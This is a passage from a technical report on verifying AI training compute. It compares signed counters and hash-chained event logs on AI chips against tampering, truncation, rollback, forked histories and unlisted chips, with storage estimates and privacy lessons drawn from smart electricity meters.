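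The toy hash would not prevent an operator from falsifying the log. With record 2 at 0, setting record 3 to 28 and record 4 to 2 brings the head back to 633, and the log then shows less than half of the work. A person can find those two numbers by hand in a minute, but SHA-256 has no known shortcut of this kind.

An inspector who finds a wrong head knows that something changed but not where. The inspector can narrow it down by checking any earlier heads they have. If the head after record 1 still matches and the head after record 2 doesn't, the edit was to record 2.

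### Signing the chain head

The chip doesn't need to sign each record, because a signature on the chain head covers every record up to that point. When the inspector asks, the chip signs the head, the latest record's number and the inspector's nonce. The message has the same layout as the signed counter reading, except that the 32-byte head and an 8-byte record number replace the counter's value and unit, which brings the total from 198 bytes to 224.

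A log can record events faster if it signs less often, because signatures are slow to compute. In Crosby and Wallach's prototype, signing took 83% of the processor time needed to add an event. The prototype handled 1,750 events a second when it signed after each one, and Crosby and Wallach estimated that it could handle 17,000 if it signed after every sixteenth.

The gap between signing and hashing was wider on a small device. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) reports about 20 milliseconds for a signature on an ARM development board, against 0.056 milliseconds for a keyed hash (a hash that only someone with a secret key can calculate). At 20 milliseconds per signature, a chip that launched 10,000 kernels a second would need 200 seconds to sign one second of launches. A modern signing circuit would be faster, but signing once a day or on request avoids the problem.

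Cryptographers have also designed schemes for signing long logs more efficiently. Shepherd and colleagues warn against LogFAS and two variants of FssAgg, after published attacks recovered their secret keys and forged log entries. A plain hash chain with an ordinary signature on its latest hash is safer for a record that may have to remain trustworthy for years.

### What the chip has to protect

The records themselves can go on ordinary disks that the operator controls. Crosby and Wallach divide trust in a similar way. In their model, a trusted client creates an event, an untrusted logger stores it, and an auditor makes the logger prove that the event is still there. Here, the chip is the client, the operator's storage is the logger, and the inspector is the auditor. If the operator destroyed the disks, the chain would show that records were missing, but it couldn't be used to recover them.

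The protected state is therefore the 32-byte chain head and the 8-byte record number, for a total of 40 bytes, compared with 10 or 12 bytes for a counter. The extra 28 or 30 bytes don't matter on a chip with billions of transistors. Both designs also need a signing key.

Power failures are harder to handle with a log than with a counter, because a chip can round up a counter's total after losing power but can't round a hash. If the chip resumed from a head it had saved an hour earlier, up to 60 one-minute records already on the disk would no longer fit into the chain. The chip could save the head after every record, but that would take 2.6 million writes to flash memory in five years, compared with 43,800 for an hourly copy of a counter. Spreading the writes over 100 blocks of flash would reduce them to about 26,000 per block. A capacitor could also power one last save, as it does for a counter.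 If both measures fail, the chip should write a restart record containing the head it resumed from, so that the inspector knows which records are in doubt.

Some software logging systems keep far more secret data in memory. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) reports that an earlier system, KennyLoggings, prepares about 3.2 MB of secret keys in advance, while the paper's own system, Nitro, needs 1.2 KB for a machine with 36 logical processor cores. These systems tag records with keyed hashes and keep changing the keys, so that an intruder who takes over the computer can't forge older tags. A chip that protects the head of its hash chain doesn't need a supply of changing keys.

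### Storage for 90 days

Counters and event logs differ mainly in how much storage they need off the chip. The table uses 200 bytes for each record, rounding up the 198-byte counter reading. The rates are assumptions, and the totals are for the example site of 10,000 chips.

| What the chip writes | Records per chip | Storage per chip | Storage for the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed counter reading, once a day | 90 | 18 kB | 180 MB |
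| Job record, 20 a day | 1,800 | 360 kB | 3.6 GB |
| Checkpoint record, one an hour | 2,160 | 432 kB | 4.3 GB |
| Interval record, one a minute | 129,600 | 26 MB | 259 GB |
| Launch record, 10,000 a second | 7.8 × 10^10 | 15.6 TB | 156 PB |

A per-job log takes 20 times as much space as daily counter readings, and a per-minute log takes 1,440 times as much, but even the per-minute log for the whole site would fit on one hard drive. If the chips logged every launch, together they would write 20 GB a second around the clock and fill about 5,200 drives of 30 TB each.

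Measurements by Vellaisamy and colleagues can be used to check the assumed rate of 10,000 launches a second. On an H100, the small language model Llama-3.2-1B made 850 launches in 22 milliseconds to process a 512-token prompt, or about 39,000 launches a second. The number of launches barely depends on prompt length, so when a prompt 16 times as long took 586 milliseconds, the rate dropped to about 1,450 a second. OLMoE, which sends each token through only some of its parts, made 13,741 launches in 260.5 milliseconds, or about 53,000 a second.

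At those rates, 90 days of launch records would take between 2.3 and 82 TB per chip, so 15.6 TB is a reasonable middle figure. The tests used small models answering prompts on a single chip. Large training runs use bigger matrices, so each launch keeps the chip busy longer, and their storage needs are probably nearer the low end. But even 2.3 TB per chip adds up to 23 PB for the site.

Petrie and Aarne got a much smaller number, 78 GB a chip over the 90 days, from a rough estimate of 10 kernels a second at 1 KB each. The rates measured on the H100 are 145 to 5,300 times higher. Petrie and Aarne thought even their figure would cause trouble at scale, because a cluster of a million chips would produce 10 GB a second, more than a solid-state drive can write. At the measured rates, a much smaller cluster would exceed that write speed.

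Launches are repetitive, so a launch log can be made much smaller. One run of OLMoE launched 93,053 kernels with only 222 different names. If the log described each kernel once and then recorded each launch as a two-byte number, the site would need 1.56 PB instead of 156 PB, but the log would lose the time and size of each launch. The running hash in the one-minute record takes no extra storage, and the operator could keep detailed lists for only a random sample of minutes.

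A hash of a checkpoint or memory snapshot is useful only while the data behind it still exist, so the operator must store the data as well as the hash. An H100 has 80 GB of memory. One snapshot a day from every chip would add only 18 kB of records per chip but require the operator to keep 7.2 TB of snapshots per chip, or 72 PB for the site. Taking snapshots from a random 1% of the chips each day would reduce that to 720 TB.

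### Checking the log and proving one record

To check a log, the inspector first requests a signed head and verifies its signature and nonce. The operator then supplies the records, and the inspector applies the linking rule from the first record, or from the last one checked on a previous visit, to the end. The result must equal the signed head. The inspector also checks that the record numbers have no gaps, that each interval begins when the previous one ended, and that no interval contains more operations than the chip could perform in that time. These checks don't test the labels, which the inspector can examine next.

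At an assumed speed of 500 MB a second, one processor core could hash the site's 259 GB of one-minute records in about nine minutes. Hashing 156 PB of launch records would take the same core ten years, but the inspector could split the work across cores because each chip has its own chain.

A hash chain is inefficient when the inspector wants to see only one record. To prove that the record belongs under the signed head, the operator has to supply every later record so that the inspector can recalculate the rest of the chain. For a record in the middle of a chip's one-minute log, that is about 64,800 records, or 11 MB. If the chip instead hashes each record first and chains those hashes, the operator can send a 32-byte hash in place of each later record, which reduces the total to 2.1 MB and keeps the contents of those records private.

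A hash tree does much better. Suppose the log has four records. The logger hashes each one, then joins hashes 1 and 2 and hashes the pair, and does the same with hashes 3 and 4. It then joins and hashes the two results to get a single value called the root, which serves as the chain head. To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator sends that record, the hash of record 4 and the combined hash of records 1 and 2. The inspector hashes record 3, uses the two supplied hashes to recompute the root, and compares it with the signed root.

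A proof for four records needs two hashes, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a chip's 129,600 one-minute records, the proof is 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. If one tree covered all 1.3 billion records from the site, the proof would be 31 hashes, or 992 bytes. In Crosby and Wallach's example of a log of 80 million events, a hash chain might require 800 MB to prove that one event is present, while their prototype needed 3 KB.

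Their tree can also show that today's log still contains every record it held at an earlier visit. The inspector keeps the old root, and the operator sends only the hashes needed to rebuild both the old root and the new one. These proofs were 1,200 to 2,500 bytes long, even when two million events lay between the two roots. With a plain chain, the inspector has to go through every record added since the earlier visit.

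The tree also needs storage. In the prototype, the logs took 14.0 GB and the tree added another 13.6 GB, partly because each node also held data for searching. A bare tree with 32-byte hashes would add about 83 GB to the example site's 259 GB. The chip would also have to protect slightly more data, because extending a tree requires up to one hash per level, which is 544 bytes after 90 days of one-minute records and 704 bytes after five years.

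With search data in the tree, an operator can delete old records and prove that they all met an agreed condition. Crosby and Wallach deleted every event in a four-million-event log except those from one server, which reduced the log to 2.29% of its original size. An AI data centre could likewise delete the records of idle minutes after, say, a year and prove that none of them recorded any work.

A chain is simpler and is enough if the inspector will collect the whole log. A tree is worth the added complexity when the inspector wants to sample records or the operator is unwilling to hand over all of them.

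### Overheads measured in earlier systems

None of the systems that researchers have measured recorded the work of an AI chip, so the results are at best a guide to speed and storage. EmLog, by Shepherd and colleagues, ran on a board typical of smart home devices, inside an isolated part of the processor that ordinary software can't reach. It handled 430 to 625 records a second and used almost five times as much storage as the raw logs. It is easily fast enough for one record a minute but far too slow to record every launch.

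The fivefold increase in storage came mainly from fixed-size text fields and the secure storage system's housekeeping data, not from hash chaining. EmLog gave every entry a 256-byte text field, although entries in its three test sets averaged between 94 and 165 characters. Storage per record fell from about 1.6 kB when ten records were saved at a time to 0.6 kB when a thousand were. In the 200-byte record for AI chips, the hash link takes up 32 bytes, adding 19% to the other 168.

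*Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes a later scheme that leaves even less on a smart device. The only extra data the device stores is the current chain hash. For each record, the device calculates two hashes and sends one, with a timestamp, to a trusted server called a notary. The notary builds a hash tree each hour and then discards most of it, keeping about 8 KB per device no matter how many records there were. This is enough to locate any later tampering to within a second.

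That fixed size saves space only on busy logs. The notary could keep 257 record hashes of 32 bytes each in the same space, and a chip that logs once a minute writes only 60 records an hour. Speed wouldn't be a problem at that rate, since Koisser and Sadeghi's server processed about 700,000 records a second and the example site would send 167. If the site logged 10,000 launches a second on each chip, it would need about 140 such servers.

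These smart-device schemes assume the device is honest until an attacker breaks in, and they protect the records made before the break-in. An AI chip's operator may be hostile from the start and has physical access to the hardware. Shepherd and colleagues urge caution about using EmLog in military or government settings, where attacks on the hardware are a realistic threat.

SecX is closer in this respect, because its meters are circuits that none of the companies involved controls. Kalayappan and Sarangi report that it reduces performance by 0.03%, takes up 0.32% of the processor's area and uses about one watt. Their log has one entry per task, so the figures are evidence that logging jobs in hardware adds little overhead, but they don't show how much logging every launch would add.

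Newer measurements come from ordinary servers, where logs record each request a program makes to the operating system. Zhao and colleagues found that QuickLog2, an earlier tamper-evident system, used between 16% and 895% as much processor time as the programs it was logging. Nitro, a newer system, performed 10 to 25 times better than existing systems in stress tests and 2 to 10 times better in realistic ones, partly because each processor core had its own tags and keys and so didn't have to wait for the others. In a data centre where each chip keeps its own chain, the chips don't have to wait for each other either.

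The most worrying result for AI chips is that, under heavy load, the other systems in the comparison lost 31% to 98% of their data, while Nitro lost almost none. An operator could deliberately overload a log that loses records this way and blame the gaps on normal heavy use. The specification therefore has to define what the chip does when its buffer is full. The chip could stop accepting kernels until the log catches up, or carry on and record how many events it dropped. Stopping is the safer rule, because an operator with something to hide would much prefer that the chip carry on. At one record a minute, the chip should hardly ever have to stop.

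## Testing each design against missing and outdated records

Even if a chip writes every record, its log can be incomplete, because the operator stores the records. The operator also has the chips and can influence which ones an inspector sees.

Suppose the inspector of the example site asks each of the 10,000 chips for a signed value once a day and keeps the replies. The value is a reading in the counter design and a chain head in the log design, where each chip writes one record a minute. Unless stated otherwise, each chip's meter and key work properly, and the operator can't alter the chip's protected state.

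### A record removed from the middle

The toy chain of four hourly records had the hashes 689, 566, 597 and 633. If the operator deletes record 2, record 3 still contains record 2's hash, 566, but the record before it now has the hash 689. The hashes don't match, and the record numbers jump from 1 to 3. The operator could renumber the remaining records and recalculate their hashes, which would give a consistent chain ending in 193. But the chip still holds 633 and signs it as the head of the chain.

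Schneier and Kelsey point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that cryptography can only detect such deletions. Preventing them takes a medium that nobody can erase, such as a write-once disk or a paper printout.

An operator might also lose thousands of records at once and blame a faulty disk. Koisser and Sadeghi acknowledge a similar weakness in their scheme, where someone can hide one change by making many others around it. The specification should therefore count every missing minute as a minute at peak speed, or 6 × 10^16 operations. If 1% of the site's records for the 90 days were missing, 7.8 × 10^23 operations would be unexplained, about 8% of the EU threshold. If 13% were missing, an operator could hide an entire run of 10^25 operations in the gaps.

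A counter keeps a running total rather than separate records, so the operator can't remove Tuesday's work from Wednesday's total and leave the rest. Losing a reading also does little harm. In the one-chip example, two midnight readings were 1.03680 × 10^21 and 1.07136 × 10^21, and at the same pace the next would be 1.10592 × 10^21. If the middle reading disappeared, the inspector could still calculate from the other two that the chip performed 6.912 × 10^19 operations in two days, but not how many it performed each day.

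This protection depends on having a correct total for every chip. A chip's total is too small if somebody resets its counter or a faulty meter undercounts its work, and a chip that the inspector doesn't know about contributes no total.

### Truncation

If the operator deletes record 4 of the toy chain instead, the remaining three records end in 597 and all their links are correct. Each hash covers only what came before it, so the first three records are the same whether or not a fourth ever existed. An inspector who has only the file can't tell that the last record is missing.

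Someone who tampers with records often wants to remove the newest ones. Ma and Tsudik observe in *A New Approach to Secure Logging* that an intruder would naturally want to delete the entries written just before the break-in.

To detect truncation, the inspector needs the latest hash or the expected number of records from another source. A working AI chip has both in its protected state. On request it signs the head 633 and the record number 4, which don't match a file that stops at record 3. Truncation is then as easy to detect as a gap in the middle. But if the inspector copies the log from the operator's disks and checks it against last week's signed head, the operator could have removed any of this week's records.

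### Earlier schemes against truncation

Research on truncation mostly concerns ordinary computers that an intruder might take over. An intruder who does so can access everything in memory, including the current chain head and any secret keys.

Schneier and Kelsey's 1998 scheme limits what an intruder can forge with a stolen key. The computer tags each record with a keyed hash, hashes the key to make the next key, and erases the old one. An intruder who breaks in after record 1,000 finds only the key for record 1,001 and can't compute earlier keys from it, so they can't forge the first 1,000 records. The computer also sends its starting key to a trusted server before logging begins, so an intruder can't delete the whole log and claim that it never existed. When the log is complete, the computer adds a closing record and erases the last key, so nobody can shorten the log and add a new closing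 record.

Schneier and Kelsey expected the server to detect any deletion the next time the computer contacted it. Ten years later, Ma and Tsudik disagreed about logs that are still open. The server has no count of how many records such a log should contain, so a log cut from 1,000 records to 900 looks the same as one that only ever had 900. The intruder couldn't add a valid record 901, because the computer has erased the key for it, so the server would detect the deletion if the log had to continue. But if the computer stops logging, it may look as if it has broken down.

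*Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001; first version 1998) describes a scheme that also uses changing keys. According to Ma and Tsudik, the computer numbers the entries within each period and ends the period with a special entry stating how many there were. If an entry were missing from a completed period, the count would not match. An intruder could still delete the last few periods along with their closing entries, so Ma and Tsudik classify this scheme as vulnerable to truncation too.

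Their own solution replaces the separate tags with one running tag for the whole log:

t_i = H(t_(i−1) || m_i)

Here m_i is the keyed hash of record i, and t_i is the running tag after that record. The computer overwrites the old tag each time and erases the old key. After 1,000 records, it has only t_1000. That tag doesn't match a log cut to 900 records, and an intruder can't calculate t_900 from it. As in the 1998 scheme, a commitment at the start protects against deletion of the whole log, and a closing record shows that the log ended normally.

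Ma and Tsudik also built versions with digital signatures, which anyone can check without a secret key. The fastest version took 5.55 milliseconds per record on a laptop of the time, and checking 10,000 records took 21 seconds. At that speed, checking the example site's 1.3 billion one-minute records would take one machine 32 days, compared with about nine minutes for a plain hash chain on a modern processor core. Shepherd and colleagues' warning about broken FssAgg schemes also applies to this family of signatures.

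Like the smart-device schemes, the running tag does not protect against an operator who is hostile from the start. Such an operator could keep copies of the old tags and keys and go back to record 900 at any time. An AI chip can prevent this only by keeping the latest value in its protected state.

Another solution is to make the log's length predictable. Ma and Tsudik considered writing records at a fixed rate but rejected it, because most systems log irregular events and a fixed rate would waste some of their capacity. A chip that writes a record every minute already has a fixed rate. If its log stops at 14:00 and the chip ran until midnight, 600 records are missing. The operator could claim the chip was off, so the inspector would still need evidence that it was running.

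Koisser and Sadeghi's notary gets a similar benefit from a deadline. At the start of each hour, the device must send the previous hour's final chain hash. An intruder can't produce a valid hash for a shortened log, so the notary detects either a wrong hash or a missing one. A daily request for a signed head would do the same for an AI chip.

### Old values and rollback

A signed value from an earlier visit fails in both designs because it contains the wrong nonce. But a correct nonce shows only that the chip signed its reply after the inspector sent the request. The operator's software carries the messages, so a reply that arrives a week later could describe the chip at any moment in that week. With a one-hour deadline, each chip could perform at most 3.6 × 10^18 operations between signing the value and its delivery, and the next signed value would include them.

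Rollback is harder to detect because the chip itself now holds the old state. *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017) studies the problem in trusted execution environments, isolated areas of a processor that the computer's owner can't read or alter. A program in such an area must save its data on an ordinary disk, and the owner can later supply an older copy. Encryption and signatures don't prevent this because the older copy is genuine.

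The usual defence against outdated records is a hardware counter that rises with every save. The program stores the counter's value with the data, so if the counter stands at 57 and the stored value is 52, the data are out of date. Brandenburger and colleagues warn that a crash after the counter rises but before the save is complete can produce the same mismatch. The program can't distinguish the two cases, so it may wrongly flag an honest owner.

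*CRISP* (Hartono, Brito and Fetzer, 2024) describes a system that refuses to run when it finds such a mismatch. Because hardware counters are slow, the system can raise the counter once for several saves. Until the counter rises, an attacker can undo the latest saves without detection. An AI chip that protects its state only at intervals would have the same weakness during each interval.

If the chip's own defences fail to stop a rollback, the inspector has to find it by comparing signed values. Comparing counter totals can miss the rollback, because the total can climb past its earlier value before the next reading. Suppose the inspector reads a chip on day 30, when the total is 1.04 × 10^21, and again on day 90. Somebody resets the counter to zero just after the first reading, and by day 90 it has reached 2.07 × 10^21. The total has risen, as expected, but by only half of the work done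 since day 30. The restart count might expose the reset if it has fallen too. A reading on day 31 would have exposed it, since the total would have been only 3.5 × 10^19.

A log gives more lasting evidence of a rollback than a counter does. The inspector checks that the head signed on day 30 still appears in the chain on day 90, at the same record number. A chip that has gone back to an earlier state writes different records from then on, so the old head can't appear in its chain.

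Neither sign appears if the chip returns to a state later than the inspector's last signed value, because the new counter reading is still higher than the last one and the last signed head is still in the chain. With one-minute records, the lost work would leave a gap in the timestamps, but so would a power cut. Checking for gaps also requires a reliable clock, and O'Gara and colleagues list how to protect a chip's clock from being slowed down or sped up as a research question.

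### How often to collect signed values

The time between signed values determines how much work could go unrecorded in a single failure. At peak speed, the chips in the example could do the following amounts of work.

| Time between signed values | Operations by one chip | Operations by the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 3.6 × 10^18 | 3.6 × 10^22 |
| 1 day | 8.6 × 10^19 | 8.6 × 10^23 |
| 30 days | 2.6 × 10^21 | 2.6 × 10^25 |
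| 90 days | 7.8 × 10^21 | 7.8 × 10^25 |

The whole site needs 11.6 days at peak speed to perform 10^25 operations, the EU threshold. A run that crosses the threshold could therefore fit between two monthly readings, but not between two weekly ones.

Schneier and Kelsey would set how often a computer contacts the server according to the risk of a break-in. If the designers expect a break-in every minute, the computer should send its log to the server at least once or twice a minute. AI chips could report frequently without using much storage, since hourly signed values from the whole site would take up less than 5 GB in 90 days with either design.

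Frequent readings don't protect against repeated rollback. An operator who can restore a chip's state once can probably do it again, and the missing work would add up. The chips would then seem idle for much of the quarter, and the inspector would have to compare their totals with outside evidence, such as the site's electricity use.

### Two versions of one log

If a regulator and a treaty partner both inspect the same site, the operator could show them different histories. Brandenburger and colleagues call the equivalent problem in their systems a forking attack. The computer's owner runs several copies of a protected program from different saved states and connects each client to only one of them. Each client gets consistent answers, so it can't discover the deception alone. Some protocols ensure that once two clients' histories have diverged, the owner can never merge them again without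 detection. The clients can then find the conflict by contacting each other directly.

Two conflicting logs from an AI chip can both end in a freshly signed head only if someone has rolled back the chip or copied its private key. An inspector who accepts a log without a freshly signed head is much easier to deceive.

Inspectors can detect conflicting logs by comparing the heads they received. Two heads with the same record number must be identical. If one head is later, the log behind it must contain the earlier head. A head is a 32-byte hash that doesn't reveal the jobs behind it, so even inspectors who distrust each other could exchange heads.

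Counter readings are less useful for this comparison. Two readings from different days conflict only if the later one is lower, or if the total rose faster than the chip could work. The operator could also explain the same total in two ways, telling the regulator that the chips served users and the treaty partner that they trained small models. In a log, the job labels are part of the chain, so both inspectors see the same labels, whether or not they are true.

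Schneier and Kelsey suggest linking the logs of different machines. Two machines exchange their latest chain hashes and record the exchange, so each log contains evidence of the other. If the chips in a data centre did this every hour, an operator who wanted a second history for one chip would also need matching histories for the chips it had exchanged hashes with. This would help even though all the chips belong to the same operator, provided the protected state of most of them is intact.

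### Work that the chip never recorded

Both designs protect only what is recorded. Schneier and Kelsey note that once an intruder controls a machine, it will log whatever the intruder wants. Kelsey made the same point in a message quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), writing that such logs "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written". If an AI chip's meter misses a fifth of the work, the signed total and the operations in the log will both be a fifth too low.

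An inspector with only counters can compare chips that worked on the same job. Large training runs usually divide their work fairly evenly, so a chip whose total rose much less than the others' would deserve a closer look. This comparison can't detect undercounting that affects all the counters equally.

A log allows more comparisons because it records several quantities for every minute. A chip that exchanged a lot of data with other chips but logged no operations would be suspicious. The inspector could also rerun some of the logged kernels on a trusted chip, using inputs of the same size, and check whether the operation count matches the log.

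An unrecorded hour leaves a gap in a log of one-minute records. But in a log with one record per job, an unrecorded job may leave no trace, because the next job gets the next record number.

### A chip missing from the inventory

Even perfect records from 10,000 listed chips don't cover the work of an unlisted chip next to them. O'Gara and colleagues argue that inspectors have to know which devices a training cluster contains. Otherwise, its operator can conceal work by reporting selectively. At 40% of peak speed, about 3,200 unlisted chips could perform 10^25 operations in 90 days. Fewer would be enough if the operator also used listed chips for the run and described their work falsely.

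The inventory should therefore not depend only on the operator's declaration. O'Gara and colleagues propose a registry of the chips' public keys, which inspectors could check against ownership records. The manufacturer could add each chip before selling it, and the inspector could then ask where every chip sold to the operator is now. But chips can change hands without the records being updated. O'Gara and colleagues cite evidence that buyers have diverted large numbers of AI chips to countries under export controls.

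Inspectors have to look for listed chips in the racks to find missing ones, and look up installed chips on the list to find undeclared ones. Suppose a site has 10,000 listed chips and 100 unlisted ones. An inspector who checks 300 installed chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one that is unlisted. If there were 3,200 unlisted chips, 20 random checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding one. These figures assume that inspectors can enter every room and identify each chip correctly. The checks can't find chips in another building.

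O'Gara and colleagues expect video surveillance and tamper-evident seals to help, but they note that there are limits to how thorough on-site inspections can be. A signed reply doesn't prove that the chip in front of the inspector produced it, since the operator's software could forward the request elsewhere. One method they describe uses servers at known locations to time a chip's signed replies. A quick reply limits how far the chip can be from the server.

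Inspectors could also use the network to find unlisted chips. Cluster management software can display a detailed map of the connected devices, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt whether inspectors could rely on it without leaving easy opportunities for tampering. The hardware itself provides less information. A network switch, for instance, only has information about the devices directly connected to it.

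Chips could also check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data, and encrypt the traffic between them. An unregistered chip would then lack the key needed to join the cluster. O'Gara and colleagues say that current chips would probably need extra encryption hardware for this. They also warn that developers are learning to train one model across several distant clusters, which makes it harder to tell how many chips took part.

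Event logs could help with this check because the 200-byte record includes the amounts of data sent to and received from other chips. If the listed chips together received much more from other chips than they sent, some of the data came from an unlisted chip. An unlisted chip that sent and received equal amounts would leave no such difference, so it would be better to log the identity of the chip at the other end. A cumulative count of operations includes no comparable information about data transfers.

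### A chip reported broken or lost

Chips fail often enough in large clusters that O'Gara and colleagues want any verification method to allow for replacements. One of their open questions is how to securely update the list of permitted chips.

Suppose a chip fails at 15:00 on day 60, fifteen hours after its last signed value. With a counter, the inspector has the total up to midnight. The chip could have performed at most 5.4 × 10^19 operations between then and the failure, but nobody can verify the actual number.

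With a log, the 84,960 records from the first 59 days are still on the operator's disks, and the inspector can check them against the midnight head. The disks also hold 900 records from the last fifteen hours, which may be accurate but aren't covered by a signature. Anyone can calculate SHA-256 hashes, so the operator could have shortened or rewritten that part of the log after the chip failed.

If the disks are lost as well, the counter leaves better evidence. Its last reading still contains the chip's total up to midnight, whereas the signed head shows only how many records existed. Koisser and Sadeghi reduce this risk for smart devices by giving other devices that took part in an event a receipt, which proves that the event was logged even if somebody later destroys the log. Linked logs would also help, because a partner chip's log might contain the dead chip's head from 14:00, in which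 case only the final hour would lack protection.

Suppose that 2% of the site's chips, or 200, fail during the 90 days. With daily signed values, those chips could have performed at most 1.7 × 10^22 unverifiable operations in total. If the inspector collected values only on the first and last days, the limit would be close to 1.6 × 10^24, or 16% of the EU threshold.

The inspector should ask to see every chip that the operator reports as broken. If a chip's arithmetic units have failed but the part that signs still works, it could provide a final value. A chip that can't sign needs a closer examination. O'Gara and colleagues describe chips that erase their private keys or destroy some of their own circuits when they detect tampering. To an inspector who only sends requests, such a chip would seem to have failed normally. A tamper-evident enclosure could help distinguish tampering from ordinary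 failure.

A lost chip is more worrying because it may still be working somewhere. If it disappears on day 60, it could perform another 2.6 × 10^21 operations at peak speed by day 90. The registry should mark its key as retired so chips that check identities refuse to connect to it. Under offline licensing, the chip would stop working when its allowance ran out. Without either safeguard, the inspector can only add the chip's possible work to the unexplained total until somebody finds it.

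### Failures and detecting signs

The table assumes that the inspector uses a new nonce for every request and keeps all earlier signed values.

| Failure | Does a counter expose it? | Does an event log expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| Record removed from the middle | The problem doesn't arise, because later totals include the work | Yes: a broken link, a jump in record numbers or the wrong head |
| Truncation | The problem doesn't arise, because the total has no newest part to remove | Yes, if the chip signs its current head; records after the last signed head are otherwise unprotected |
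| Old value presented as new | Yes: the wrong nonce | Yes: the wrong nonce |
| Rollback to before the last signed value | Only if the next total is lower than an earlier one | Yes: an earlier signed head is missing from the chain |
| Rollback to after the last signed value | Not from the totals; the chip may seem unusually idle | Perhaps: a gap in the timestamps, which could also be a power cut |
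| Two versions shown to two inspectors | Only if they compare readings and find a fall or an impossible rise | Yes, if they compare heads |
| Work never recorded | Perhaps: a much lower total than similar chips have | Perhaps: missing minutes, or data traffic that doesn't fit the operations |
| Chip left off the inventory | No; inspectors need physical checks and sales records | Perhaps: traffic with an unlisted chip, if the log identifies both ends |
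| Chip reported broken or lost | It stops replying; evidence ends at the last signed reading | It stops replying; verifiable evidence ends at the last signed head, but earlier records survive off the chip |

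## Deciding what auditors are allowed to learn

An operator that has broken no rules can still have good reasons for secrecy. Records that help an inspector look for an undeclared training run could also help a competitor guess when the next model is due. A specification therefore has to settle both what the chip records and what the inspector may see.

### What each record reveals about the site

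The inspector can infer only the chips' average speed, 40% of peak, from the example site's 90-day total of 3.1 × 10^25 operations, and that average would be of little use to a competitor.

Daily totals reveal more. Suppose the site performs 2.6 × 10^23 operations a day until day 20, then 4.5 × 10^23 a day until day 60, and then drops back. The inspector might conclude that a large training run started on day 20, lasted 40 days and took about 7.6 × 10^24 operations, though the extra work could also have come from a big customer who left after 40 days.

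With per-minute totals, the inspector could probably also see problems in the training run. Chips that train one model together constantly exchange results, so a single broken chip can halt thousands of others. Their totals would all fall to zero within a minute or two and recover together after the restart. Chips that answer customers' questions would be busiest when the customers are awake, so their totals might show what part of the world those customers live in.

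Job records give the size and length of each job. If a record shows a training run of 7.6 × 10^24 operations, and the inspector learns elsewhere that the developer used 10^13 tokens of text, the inspector can estimate that the model has about 127 billion active parameters, because training takes about six operations per parameter per token.

| What the inspector sees | What follows by arithmetic | What is plausible but not demonstrated for AI sites |
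|---|---|---|
| One 90-day total | Average use | Little more |
| Daily totals | Busy and quiet days | When large runs began and ended |
| Minute totals | Rises and falls from one minute to the next | Failures, restarts, and the daily rhythm of customer demand |
| Job records | Number, length and size of the declared jobs | Model size, training methods and customers |

The middle column assumes accurate meters and, for job records, honest labels. The closest evidence for the right-hand column is Ansari's report that classifiers have recognised AI training in cooperative cloud settings. That doesn't mean anyone could recognise training from one number a minute.

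### How often to read a counter

A counter is more private than a log only if the inspector reads it rarely. An inspector who reads a chip's counter every minute for 90 days has 129,600 readings and can subtract each from the next to find how much work the chip did each minute. A log with one-minute entries would add kernel hashes, data traffic and job labels, but would show nearly the same trace of the chip's activity.

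A log can reveal less to an inspector than a counter does. If the operator keeps the records and the inspector collects only a signed chain head every hour, the inspector gets 2,160 hashes per chip in 90 days and no totals. Hourly counter readings would reveal 2,160 totals per chip over the same period.

This creates a conflict for the counter design, because frequent readings also limit how much work can go unrecorded after a rollback or a failure. Daily readings are a reasonable compromise for the example site because they keep the unrecorded work under a tenth of the EU threshold without showing what happened within the day.

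### What electricity meters reveal about households

Electricity suppliers have already faced this choice. An old-fashioned meter keeps a running total, which the supplier might read once a year. A smart meter records consumption over short intervals, often 15 or 30 minutes, so the supplier can charge different prices at different times of day.

Researchers soon showed that readings at the shorter intervals revealed more than billing required. In 2013 Chen, Barker and colleagues recorded when people were home in two houses and compared this with simple statistics from the smart meter data, such as the average power and how much it varied. Electricity use generally changed when somebody was home. The sample was small, but the method needed no sensors beyond the meter.

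*Plug-in privacy for Smart Metering billing* (Jawurek, Johns and Kerschbaum, 2011) explains that a profile can also show when a family gets up, whether they shower in the morning, when they leave for work and how often they do the laundry, especially when combined with water and heat readings. *Privacy-Preserving Smart Metering* (Rial and Danezis, 2010) adds working hours and patterns of prayer or fasting. Activities that use their own appliance, such as watching television, are easier to infer than cleaning or socialising.

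The obvious remedy is a longer interval. Eibl and Engel (2015) expected longer intervals to give more privacy. In *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy*, they studied how the interval affects edge detection, a common way of identifying appliances from sudden changes in a home's power use. The privacy benefit against other inferences is less clear. *The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research had shown that smart-meter data can reveal sensitive social and demographic characteristics, but had mostly left open how the result depends on the interval.

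The evidence transfers only partly to AI chips. A house has a few dozen appliances, many with a recognisable pattern of use, whereas a data centre may run hundreds of jobs that blur together in the site's total. But a training run that occupies most of the site would still stand out. The one-minute interval suggested for chip logs would also show more detail than a 15-minute meter interval. Even without a published experiment on an AI site, operators are probably right to expect such records to leak secrets.

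### Proving a bill without showing the readings

Public anger about privacy stopped the smart-meter roll-out in the Netherlands, according to Jawurek and colleagues. Their paper and the one by Rial and Danezis both describe cryptography that lets customers prove their bill is correct while keeping the readings at home.

In Jawurek and colleagues' scheme, the meter commits to each reading and signs the commitments. A small computer in the home intercepts the readings, multiplies each by the price for its interval and adds up the results. It sends the supplier only the bill, the signed commitments and one combined random number. The supplier can then combine the commitments, weighting each by its price, and check that the result matches the bill. The home computer needs no special protection because it can't produce a false bill that passes this check.

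With 96 readings a day, the meter's part took 126 milliseconds on a laptop processor, and the supplier's check took about 9. The scheme sent 27,284 bytes a day instead of 384, about 70 times as much, but Jawurek and colleagues thought even a slow mobile connection could handle it.

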